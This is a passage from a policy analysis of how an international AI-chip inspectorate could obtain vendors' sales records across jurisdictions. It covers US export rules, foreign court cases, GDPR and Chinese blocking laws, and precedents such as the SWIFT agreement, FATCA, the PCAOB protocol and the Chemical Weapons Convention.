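The state where a company has its legal home has the most power over it. Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and TSMC is incorporated and headquartered in Taiwan. But SMIC, China's largest foundry, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and run from Shanghai. A Cayman court could order it to produce records, but its factories and managers are in China, and the managers would check with the Chinese government before complying. Several BIS rules avoid this problem because they depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

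A state has power over a local subsidiary, but not always over its foreign parent. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that having a large American subsidiary did not expose Daimler, the German carmaker, to a lawsuit in California over events in Argentina. TSMC has factories in Arizona and a sales company in California. American investigators could use these links to get records of American orders, but records of a sale from Taiwan to Japan would be harder to get.

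Where a company keeps its records matters less than it once did. Police can seize a filing cabinet or a server on their own territory, but staff can open most sales records from anywhere. American courts can order a company to produce records it controls, even if they are kept abroad. In 1983 a federal appeals court made the Swiss commodities trader Marc Rich answer a grand jury subpoena for papers in Switzerland, because the test was "control, not location". A parent company can usually demand its subsidiary's records, so an order to Nvidia in California can cover files in its Singapore office. An order to the Singapore office may not cover files in California, because a subsidiary usually has no right to its parent's records.

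A state can also use its control over something the company needs. Any country that imports chips can demand a customs declaration, which gives it a count of arrivals even if the vendor has no office there. A large market such as the European Union could make vendors report their sales as a condition of selling there. The United States has gone furthest, by attaching conditions to the use of its technology.

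### American tools in Taiwanese factories

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some goods made entirely abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip meets the production test if it is the direct product of specified technology or software covered by US export rules. It also meets the test if the factory that made it, or an essential piece of equipment in that factory, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Testing machines count as equipment.

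An AI processor that TSMC makes in Hsinchu for a Taiwanese designer, with no parts from the United States, still meets the test if a single essential machine on the production line derives from the specified American technology. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply machines to all the leading foundries, so practically every advanced AI chip TSMC makes will meet the test.

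The rule for AI chips also used to depend on the destination. Under BIS's November 2024 text, it applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to certain countries, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS later extended the rule to chips going anywhere, and Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule on remote access keeps that scope. A processor sent from Taiwan to Japan can therefore come under US export rules even if it needs no licence.

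This gives BIS a basis for demanding records of the sale, but the record-keeping duty applies only to those subject to US jurisdiction, and a foreign company could argue that it is not. BIS can also impose reporting duties on foundries directly, as it does with the quarterly reports they file under section 743.9.

TSMC obeys these rules mainly because BIS could stop American companies from selling it machines, software and spare parts, and an advanced factory can't run for long without them. Fines are a weaker threat, because Taiwan's courts would have no duty to collect them. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and stopped shipping to it in September. BIS used this approach against more Chinese organisations in 2022, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding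 the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

The November 2026 rule puts similar pressure on data centres. Those that already supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't close a data centre in Malaysia, but it can try to stop it from getting more chips, which is a serious threat to a business that plans to grow. The rule also covers later changes in how chips are used, even if the current holder had no part in exporting them.

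This kind of pressure can fail if the company's own government resists. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors anyway. Reagan lifted the controls that November. Taiwan has much less freedom to resist because it depends on the United States for arms as well as machines, but an inspection system based on the foreign direct product rule would depend on that remaining true.

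### Companies with little left to lose

The same pressure works poorly on Chinese chipmakers. Organisations on BIS's Entity List need a licence to receive items under US export rules. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and the AI chip designer Cambricon in 2022. For some listed companies, US rules cover a foreign-made chip that meets the production test if the seller knows the company is a buyer, an intermediate recipient or the end user. In December 2024 BIS added foreign direct product rules meant to impair advanced chip production by certain destinations and organisations.

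If BIS demanded the names of everyone who had bought Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it would have little left to threaten Huawei with, because it has already largely cut the company off from American technology. Huawei designs these chips itself and can have them made in China. SMIC has a little more to lose, since it may still depend on foreign machines and spare parts for some of its production. But that dependence shrinks each time a Chinese machine replaces an American one.

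The United States has more leverage over affiliates of listed companies that aren't themselves listed. They can still buy some American goods that their parents can't, and might answer questions to keep buying them. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend its restrictions to these affiliates, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The United States could also offer Huawei or SMIC renewed access to technology in return for records. In either case the companies would probably want Beijing's approval before handing over customers' names.

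China announced a similar rule in October 2025, requiring licenses for some foreign goods that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but suspended it a month later. If each side used such rules to obtain the other's sales records, companies like TSMC that depend on both could face conflicting orders.

### How American courts treat records held abroad

An American court can order a foreign company to produce records only if it has power over the company. If it does, it considers comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws and interests.

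The leading case on comity, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), arose from a light aircraft crash in Iowa. The victims sued the aircraft's makers, two companies owned by the French state, and asked for documents held in France. The companies replied that the victims had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, under which one country's authorities collect evidence for another country's courts. They added that French law forbade them to answer directly. The Supreme Court held that the Convention was optional and that judges should weigh each request. It listed five factors, which the table applies to an American demand for TSMC's delivery records.

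| Factor | How it might apply to TSMC |
|---|---|
| Importance of the records | Favours disclosure if nobody else has a reliable count |
| How specific the request is | Favours disclosure for one chip model in one quarter, less so for every customer |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | Mostly against, though American designers placed many of the orders |
| Other ways to get it | Against, if the designer has a copy or Taiwan's government will help |
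| The two states' interests | US security against Taiwan's interest in its foundries' reputation for secrecy |

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, weighed similar factors in *In re Sealed Case* (2019). Prosecutors were investigating a Hong Kong company suspected of laundering more than $100 million for a North Korean state enterprise. They subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records held in China. The banks said that Chinese law barred them from answering and that prosecutors should ask the Chinese government. The trial judge found that such a request would probably be futile, held the banks in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day. The appeals court upheld the orders, giving great weight to the American interest in stopping North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

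Two of the banks had agreed to American jurisdiction when they opened branches in the United States. The third had no branch there, but it handled dollar payments through accounts at American banks. The Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law from 2001, lets officials subpoena a foreign bank with such accounts and, if it refuses, order the American banks to close them. The foreign bank has to answer because it needs those accounts, just as TSMC needs American machines.

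No similar law allows officials to subpoena a foreign chipmaker just because it uses American equipment. Congress could try to write one. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that treated certain conduct as consent to be sued in American courts, but it stressed that the law was narrow and concerned terrorism. A judge might also give less weight to a routine count of chips than to a suspected crime involving nuclear weapons. TSMC could easily afford a fine of $50,000 a day, which comes to about $18 million a year.

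Inspectors could make little use of the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that people often describe as giving the United States access to data anywhere. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. It requires communications and cloud service providers to hand over customer data they control, wherever they store it, if investigators have a valid warrant or other order.

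The Act does not cover a chip vendor's sales ledger, because the chip buyers are not customers of a communications or cloud service. If the vendor keeps the ledger on Microsoft's cloud, the Act might help investigators get it from Microsoft, but they would still need a legal basis for the order, typically a suspected crime. The Act also allows agreements that let a foreign government send orders directly to American providers, but only for serious crimes.

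### One sale across five countries

Suppose a designer in California sells 8,000 AI processors for $240 million. A foundry in Taiwan makes them, and a nearby contractor builds them into 1,000 servers. The designer bills a company in Singapore and has the servers shipped to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A company in Shenzhen owns both the Singapore company and the data centre.

The sale needs an American licence for two reasons. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes BIS guidance that advanced AI chips still need a licence when the recipient's ultimate parent is headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Since November 2026, the designer would also need a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. But if the Singapore company hides its owner, the application will show 8,000 chips going to an apparently independent Asian business.

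If inspectors later suspect that 3,000 of the chips have left Johor, they will need records from several companies, and no single state can compel all of those companies to hand them over.

| Record | State with the clearest power to compel it | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's order, price and shipping instructions | United States | Another state where a subsidiary controls a copy |
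| Foundry's and server maker's production and delivery records | Taiwan | American pressure through machines and software, or a subpoena to a US subsidiary |
| Singapore company's accounts and copy of the invoice | Singapore | The designer's copy, from the United States |
| Data centre's delivery papers and inventory | Malaysia | An on-site check that Malaysia permits |
| Chinese parent's ownership and internal records | China | An American threat to stop future supplies, unless the parent is already cut off |

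Several of these records exist in two copies, which helps inspectors. The designer and the Singapore company each have the invoice, and the server maker's delivery note should match the data centre's. If Malaysia will not cooperate, inspectors can still learn from Taiwan how many servers left for Johor, but not how many are still there.

Singapore can find out who owns the local company if the Shenzhen parent holds the shares directly. If the parent owns it through a company in the British Virgin Islands, inspectors will have to ask a sixth government.

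The United States has already had to ask Malaysia for help with shipments like this. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted his country to check that servers "end up in the data centers that they're supposed to" (*Taipei Times*, 2025, citing the *Financial Times*). American law can require the designer to ask where the servers are going, but Malaysian officials decide who may enter the building in Johor.

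### Singapore's request for American records

In the Megaspeed case, Singapore needed American help. Its police and customs service had opened their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia without selling them in Singapore. To find out whether the servers had then left Malaysia, police needed records from the countries at both ends of the route.

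Singaporean investigators wanted information about Supermicro, an American server supplier, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the company provided limited cooperation. At a meeting on 7 July 2025, Singaporean officials asked the US authorities to help secure the company's cooperation. From September 2025, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By 12 November 2026, 16 months after the first request, Singapore said it had received only limited information or assistance regarding the company.

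Supermicro also has an office in Singapore (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). That local link to the company evidently wasn't enough for Singapore to get what it wanted. The office may not have controlled the relevant records, although neither side has explained this.

In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over the declarations. The ministry did not attribute the lack of evidence to the missing American information. The police gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and returned her passport, and she left the same day. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

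U.S. agencies have said little about cooperation. When the *Straits Times* asked, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply. The Justice Department pointed to its own March 2026 case, in which it announced the arrests of a Supermicro co-founder and two others for allegedly routing about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Supermicro does not face charges. Prosecutors may have wanted to protect that case, and grand jury secrecy could have limited what they could share, but they have not given either reason.

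The two governments were also enforcing different laws. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It was investigating possible false declarations under its own law, while the Americans were concerned with chips reaching China. A Singaporean minister discussed the case in Washington on 12 and 13 November 2026. The two governments agreed to keep talking but announced no transfer of records.

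### Why inspectors would need each home state

An international inspectorate would have fewer links to a chipmaker than any of these governments has. It could not close a market to the company or withhold machines from it, and its staff could enter the company's offices only if the state concerned had agreed. It could ask an American court for an order only if American law gave it the right to do so.

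The United States could offer to use the foreign direct product rule to collect foreign vendors' records for the inspectorate. That would work fairly well for TSMC but badly for Huawei and SMIC. China would be unlikely to let its main rival collect the evidence and decide what to pass on. The United States would presumably object just as strongly if Chinese officials collected Nvidia's records.

Inspectors would therefore have to rely on each home state to order its own vendors to answer. Such an order would bind the company under its home state's law and avoid most arguments about comity. The company could also rely on the exceptions in its customer contracts that allow disclosure when the law compels it. Malaysia and other states with data centres would have to make similar commitments, since they control access to the chips after delivery.

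Taiwan is home to the most important foundry, but it might not be able to join the agreement because most states do not recognise it and it is not a member of the United Nations. Inspectors would probably need a separate arrangement with its authorities, like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear material there.

A home state may also be slow to act, as Singapore found when it had to rely on American goodwill for Supermicro's records. Under a treaty, inspectors could at least report that a member had broken its promise.

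## Can data-protection or secrecy laws forbid sending records abroad?

A company's home state can pass a blocking law, which forbids companies to give records to foreign authorities without the state's permission. China strengthened its blocking laws in 2026. A European vendor is more likely to cite data-protection law, which protects the people named in a record. This law is a much smaller obstacle, because inspectors can count chips without knowing anyone's name.

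### Whose data is in a sales record?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers information about identifiable living people. It does not cover information about companies, including their names and contact details. If a German cloud company buys 4,000 chips, the GDPR doesn't protect the quantity, the price or the address of the data centre.

EU data-protection law does protect the employee who placed the order. In *L. H. v Ministerstvo zdravotnictví* (2025), the Czech health ministry had released certificates for COVID-19 tests it had bought, but blacked out the names and signatures of the people who had signed them for companies in China and the United Kingdom. The referring Czech court was inclined to treat these details as company data. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a representative's name and signature are personal data,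 even if they are disclosed only to show who can act for the company. An email address containing an employee's name would usually be personal data too, but a general sales address would not.

Sole traders are people who do business without forming a company, so records of their purchases are personal data too. Few buy AI chips in bulk, but under the proposed limit of 16 H100s, inspectors would want to know about one who bought 20.

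The GDPR applies to data that a vendor handles as part of an EU office's activities, wherever the handling takes place. Nvidia could not avoid it by keeping a German office's customer contacts on a server in California.

### Two conditions for sending a name abroad

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) how companies should respond when a foreign authority asks for personal data. A company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending them out of the EU, and the foreign request by itself provides neither.

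Article 6 of the GDPR lists the legal bases for processing personal data. The most useful is a legal obligation, but it has to come from EU law or a member state's law, so an American subpoena is not enough. The European Data Protection Board accepts that an international agreement can create such an obligation if it makes foreign requests binding on companies. If the agreement permits cooperation without requiring it, a company may be able to rely instead on a public-interest task laid down in EU or national law.

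The other bases are weaker. The board considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority is using official powers. A company can rely on its own legitimate interests only in exceptional cases, and it cannot use them to stockpile personal data unrelated to its business in case the police ask. So if proposals for vendors to check their buyers' identities go beyond what a vendor needs for its own business, a law should require the checks.

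The company must then find a ground for the transfer:

- The European Commission may have decided that the destination protects personal data adequately. It has done so for Japan and South Korea, but not for China.
- A binding agreement between public authorities, or another approved arrangement, may provide appropriate safeguards.
- One of the exceptions in Article 49 may apply, such as a transfer necessary for important reasons of public interest.

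The GDPR's public-interest exception applies only if EU or national law recognises the interest. The GDPR's preamble gives exchanges between tax, customs and competition authorities as examples, and a check on chip shipments is fairly similar to a customs inquiry. But the European Data Protection Board reads the GDPR's exceptions narrowly and says they are mainly for occasional transfers. Inspectors could perhaps use this one to learn who signed for a missing server, but not for quarterly reports.

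Under Article 48, a judgment or administrative decision from outside the EU is enforceable there only if it rests on an international agreement. The board applies this rule to any official request, whatever the foreign authority calls it, even if the company could refuse without penalty. The article does not ban disclosure, so a company may still answer if it meets the two general conditions. If an agreement provides only for cooperation between governments, the company should normally refer the foreign authority to its own national authority.

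The US Bureau of Industry and Security could probably avoid Article 48 of the GDPR by ordering Nvidia in California to produce its German subsidiary's records. The European Data Protection Board says the article does not apply when a foreign authority asks a parent company in its own country. But the subsidiary still needs a legal basis for sending personal data to its parent, and a ground under the GDPR for transferring it to the United States.

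### Transfers to an international inspectorate

Under the GDPR, sending personal data to an international organisation requires the same kind of legal ground as sending it to a foreign country. International organisations include any body that two or more countries set up by agreement, so an AI-chip inspectorate created that way would count. Article 48 mentions only foreign courts and authorities, not international organisations, but this would help a vendor little because the general conditions for transfers would still apply.

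States could meet those conditions by writing the safeguards into the agreement. The board's minimum list includes enforceable rights for the people concerned, limits on passing their data to others, and independent supervision and redress. Some of these would be awkward for an inspectorate, because it reports to its member states and some of them may protect personal data poorly. Its immunity from national courts would also make individual rights harder to enforce, so it would need its own complaints body.

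The Commission could instead decide that the inspectorate itself protects data adequately. The Commission made its first such decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, in July 2025.

The GDPR gives national governments more freedom than companies. It does not apply to member states' handling of data under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which might cover sending records to inspectors. It would still apply to the vendor's initial report to its government. Under its preamble, authorities' requests should be occasional and should not concern a whole filing system, so a member state that wanted quarterly reports should pass a law requiring them.

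### A record without the personal fields

A vendor can avoid most of these questions by deleting the personal details. The table shows an invented sale to a German company.

| Field | Vendor's record | Copy for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Beispiel Cloud GmbH | Unchanged |
| Chips | 4,000 H200s | Unchanged |
| Delivery date | 12 March 2026 | Unchanged |
| Shipping address | The buyer's data centre in Frankfurt | Unchanged |
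| Contact person | Anna Keller, purchasing manager | Deleted |
| Email and telephone | Keller's own | Deleted |
| Delivery note | Signed by Keller | "Signed" |

Inspectors can still add the 4,000 chips to Germany's total, match the sale with the server maker's records, and visit the data centre. Replacing Keller's name with a code would not be enough, because the GDPR treats coded data as personal if someone could use other information to identify her. If the buyer is a sole trader, the vendor could add the chips to a national total from which nobody could identify the buyer.

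Inspectors could count chips using records with the names deleted, but some investigations would need them. If 500 of the 4,000 chips disappeared, inspectors would want to interview Keller. They could ask the German authorities for her name, or for permission to interview whoever signed the delivery note.

Vendors are right to be careful, since a fine for an unlawful transfer can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, that would be billions of dollars. The Commission proposed amendments to the law in November 2025, which Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks on the text, so negotiators would have to check what has changed. Still, data-protection law gives a vendor no good reason to withhold the number of chips it sold to a company.

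### China's permission requirement

A blocking law protects the state's control over information rather than the privacy of the people in it, so deleting names from the records does not help. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies to data of every kind. It bars anyone from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the "competent authority", which the law does not identify (Gibson Dunn, 2021). For chip sales, that might be the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but the Chinese government would have to decide.

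An earlier draft of China's Data Security Law covered only data that a foreign agency had requested. According to Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, legislators dropped that condition, so a company also needs approval to volunteer data. The firm thought the ban could even cover some financial filings with the SEC. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) puts the maximum fine at RMB 5 million, or roughly $700,000. Huawei could easily afford that, but it would worry much more about defying the government that supports it.

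Article 36 covers Huawei's and SMIC's sales ledgers if the companies store them in China. It also covers copies of Nvidia's records in its Chinese offices, but not the originals in California. An international inspectorate is arguably neither a judicial nor a law-enforcement body, but no Chinese vendor would want to rely on that argument without first asking the Chinese authorities.

In the Cyber Policy Portal's translation, the same article also requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests for data according to relevant laws and treaties. If China joined a chip agreement, its officials could therefore approve the reports that the agreement required.

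Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, sets a similar permission requirement for personal information. The maximum fine is much higher, at RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's revenue. A vendor that deleted its customers' contact names would avoid this article but would still need approval under Article 36 for the rest of the record.

### The decrees of 2026

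Two Chinese decrees from 2026 matter more to inspectors than the March 2025 rules for carrying out the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Premier Li Qiang signed one of them, Decree 834 on supply-chain security, on 31 March 2026. Article 13 lets authorities act against anyone who unlawfully collects information about supply chains in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026). Other laws determine what is unlawful, so Article 13 may not add a new ban. But a research institute that questioned Chinese distributors about chip deliveries would take a greater risk than before.

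Decree 835, issued in April, targets foreign governments' demands more directly. Article 6, as given in Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), lets the State Council's legal department declare a foreign measure an improper use of jurisdiction. The department considers whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct it covers has an appropriate connection to the foreign state, and whether it harms Chinese interests. After a declaration, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. A Chinese company that needs an exemption can apply to the department, and the government may let it comply within a specified scope.

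China first used this power on 15 May 2026, against a European Commission investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission had raided the company in April 2024 because it suspected that Chinese subsidies gave Nuctech an unfair advantage in Europe. It wanted emails from employees of Nuctech's European subsidiaries. The subsidiaries are in the EU, but their emails are on the parent company's servers in China (Mei 2026, *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*).

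China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, complained that the Commission had also compelled Chinese banks to cooperate and had demanded a large amount of unrelated information in China. The Chinese order left Nuctech's subsidiaries with conflicting duties. Mei argues that European law would not excuse them for obeying it, so the Commission could fine them or draw unfavourable conclusions if they refused its demands. If they complied with the Commission, they would break Chinese law unless they had an exemption.

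China followed the Nuctech order on 19 August by blocking a similar investigation into the retailer JD.com's planned takeover of Ceconomy, a German electronics chain. According to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026), the ministry again objected to demands on banks in China.

A chip vendor could easily end up in Nuctech's position. If European inspectors ordered Huawei's German subsidiary to produce sales records stored in Shenzhen, China could block the demand even though the subsidiary and its customers were in Europe. *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction* (Roberts, Zhang and Ke, 2026) warns that other foreign regulators who demand data from China risk the same response. It also notes that China has not defined "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", so a vendor can't be sure which demands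 China will block.

Foreign companies could be affected too. According to the State Council's summary on gov.cn, Chinese citizens and organisations harmed by an improper measure can sue those who enforce it. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing, and a Chinese customer might sue it there for complying with an American demand that China had blocked. A vendor with no assets in China would face much less risk.

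These decrees target demands that China has not accepted. Article 4 of Decree 835 mentions treaties as a way to settle competing claims to jurisdiction. If China agreed to inspections, it would have little reason to declare them improper, though it could still threaten to do so during a dispute.

### Other countries' secrecy laws

France has one of the oldest blocking laws, the one the aircraft makers cited in the *Aérospatiale* case. Parliament passed it in 1968 to protect French shipping companies from American investigators and extended it to other industries in 1980. It forbids giving foreign authorities commercial information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also forbids anyone to request or supply commercial information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty provides for it. Individuals who break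 the law face up to six months in prison or a fine of €18,000, and companies face fines of up to €90,000.

The law clearly covers a French server maker's sales records if an American agency wants them as evidence. Since 2022, companies have had to notify SISSE, the government's economic security office, of such requests, and it advises them within a month on whether the law applies. Enforcement has been weak. In the best-known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000. American judges have often ordered disclosure despite the law.

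Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data stored in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. If a vendor kept its customer records on Microsoft's servers in Ireland, the article could stop Microsoft from handing them over, but it would not stop the vendor from doing so. A provider may obey a foreign order based on an international agreement. Without an agreement, it may obey only if the foreign legal system at least requires orders to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review the provider's objections.

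South Korea and Taiwan protect technology more than sales figures. South Korean companies need government approval to export certain "national core technologies" developed with state money, and must notify the government before exporting others. The list of these technologies includes methods for making advanced memory chips. Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish people who pass trade secrets about key technologies to foreign powers without authorisation. Its list of key technologies, published in December 2023, includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, which all leading AI chips use.

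A statement that TSMC shipped 8,000 processors to a server maker reveals none of these methods. Checking that number against the foundry's production could cause problems, because inspectors might start from the number of silicon wafers and ask what share of the chips on each wafer worked. That share, the yield, is among a foundry's most closely guarded secrets and could reveal how well a new process performs. Inspectors could avoid asking for it by using the packager's count of working chips.

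| Law | Does it cover sales records? | Who can allow disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Data Security Law, Article 36 | Yes, if stored in China | The competent Chinese authority |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Only personal details | The competent Chinese authority |
| China's Decree 835 | Yes, once China blocks the foreign demand | The State Council's legal department, after internal approval |
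| French blocking law | Yes, if they are evidence for foreign proceedings or could harm France | No general permit, but a treaty can provide a route |
| EU Data Act, Article 32 | Only when a foreign government asks the cloud provider | No permit, but an international agreement can make the order valid |
| South Korean technology law | Rarely, unless they reveal protected technology | The industry ministry |
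| Taiwan's National Security Act | Rarely, unless they reveal protected trade secrets | Mainly the secret's owner, subject to export controls |

### Payment data and the SWIFT agreement

Governments have settled several conflicts between one country's demand for records and another's secrecy laws. One concerned SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get large numbers of these messages from SWIFT's US data centre, which held copies of European traffic. American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006, and that September Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian data-protection law.

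The United States made written promises about how it would use the data, but from the start of 2010 SWIFT also stored messages between European banks only in Europe. The Treasury then needed European help to get them. The United States and the EU had signed a temporary agreement in November 2009, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. The two sides signed a new one in June, and it took effect on 1 August 2010.

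Under the agreement, the Treasury sends a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, explains why they are needed and is as narrow as possible. If Europol approves, the request binds SWIFT in Europe as well as in the United States. The Treasury may search the messages only when it already has reason to suspect a link to terrorism, and must delete unused data within five years. Overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block searches.

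SWIFT's move and the Parliament's vote had given the Europeans leverage, and the United States accepted limits to regain access to the data. Europol's check on American requests was less strict than it looked. In 2011 the agency's own data-protection supervisors reported that the requests were too vague to assess properly, yet Europol had approved all of them.

A chip agreement could copy this procedure by having a national authority check each request for customer names before making it binding on the vendor. Europol wanted the programme to work, but a Chinese ministry might have reasons to reject every request about a sensitive buyer. Inspectors would therefore need deadlines for answers and a way to appeal refusals.

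### Foreign banks and American taxpayers

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010 to find Americans hiding money abroad. The law required foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the US tax authority. Banks that refused faced a 30% tax on many payments from the United States. But bank-secrecy and data-protection laws in many countries forbade banks to send the information.

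In February 2012 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom announced a joint approach with the United States, and Britain signed the first agreement that September. More than 100 governments have since made such agreements, and the United States announced in June 2014 that it had reached one in substance with China. In the more common version, banks report to their own government, which passes the data on. In the other, banks report directly to the American authorities with their government's permission. Switzerland initially chose direct reporting, but in 2024 it signed an agreement to switch to reporting through its government.

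The threat of the tax led governments to negotiate, since few international banks could do without American payments. In return, the United States let governments collect the data under their own laws and promised some of them information about their taxpayers' American accounts, though it sends less than it receives.

Reporting through the home government would suit chip vendors because it removes the conflict with domestic secrecy laws. Pressuring governments to agree would be harder. Taiwan might agree in order to protect TSMC's supply of American machines, but the United States has less leverage over China because it has already cut Huawei off from most of its technology. China would also be unlikely to accept an unequal exchange when AI chips are so strategically important.

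Even an established arrangement can face new privacy claims. Belgium's data-protection authority ruled against the FATCA transfers in 2023, and did so again in 2025 after a court annulled the first decision. The GDPR preserves agreements that member states made before May 2016 if those agreements complied with EU law at the time. A new chip agreement would lack that protection, so it would need proper safeguards from the start.

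### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

China's settlement with American inspectors is the closest precedent. Since 2002, US law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the United States. For years China refused to allow full inspections, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Its revised securities law, which took effect in March 2020, barred anyone from giving foreign parties documents about securities business without official permission.

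In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. This threatened about 200 Chinese companies. In April 2022 Chinese regulators proposed dropping a rule that on-site inspections must be conducted mainly by Chinese officials, and on 26 August the two sides signed a protocol.

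According to the PCAOB, the protocol let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep what it needed and interview staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive material, such as personal data, without taking copies. China's securities regulator put more emphasis on its own role, saying the Americans would get documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews.

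The PCAOB tested the arrangement at once, sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022 it announced it had obtained complete access. It published its findings in May 2023, reporting serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits it had reviewed and three of the four PwC audits.

China could allow foreign inspectors to read confidential business records without repealing its secrecy laws. Its regulators have the power to give permission, and they used it because Chinese companies would otherwise have lost access to American investors. Inspectors of chip sales would need similar rights to choose samples and see unaltered records. China would want something in return, such as equal inspection of American vendors or easier access to advanced chips.

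China could keep its most sensitive companies away from American inspectors by taking them off the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks before the protocol, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the exchange. China could not withhold its most sensitive chip buyers in the same way, because a count that left them out would miss the chips that other members most wanted to find.

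## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention get data from industry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 29 April 1997 and has 193 members, including China and the United States. All have agreed to let foreign inspectors into private companies' plants. The treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), learns every year which plants make certain chemicals and, for the more dangerous ones, how much they make. It gets almost no customer names, so chip negotiators can learn more from the treaty about protecting commercial data than about tracing goods.

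### From the plant to The Hague

Each member state collects data from its own companies and sends the data to the OPCW through a national authority. In Britain this is DESNZ, the energy ministry, which has powers under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. American plants report to BIS, which also controls chip exports. According to the Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, BIS checks the forms and sends them to the State Department, which forwards them to the OPCW.

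Suppose a plant in Ohio makes thiodiglycol, a solvent for ballpoint-pen ink that can also be turned into mustard gas. In one year it makes 50 tonnes. It sells 30 tonnes to an American ink maker and 12 to an American distributor, exports 5 to a company in Germany, and keeps 3 in stock. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, the middle one of the treaty's three lists of chemicals. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, which reproduces part of the treaty's Verification Annex, the plant's declaration would include:

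- the plant's name, owner and address
- the chemical, and how much of it the plant could make
- the 50 tonnes produced and the 5 tonnes exported
- the country that received the exports
- the kinds of buyer at home, in this case "other industry" and "trader"
- the type of final product, if possible

The plant's annual declaration would leave out the buyers' names, the price and the amount each buyer took. The United States has to submit it within 90 days of the end of the year. The United States also has to declare what the plant expects to make at least 60 days before each year begins.

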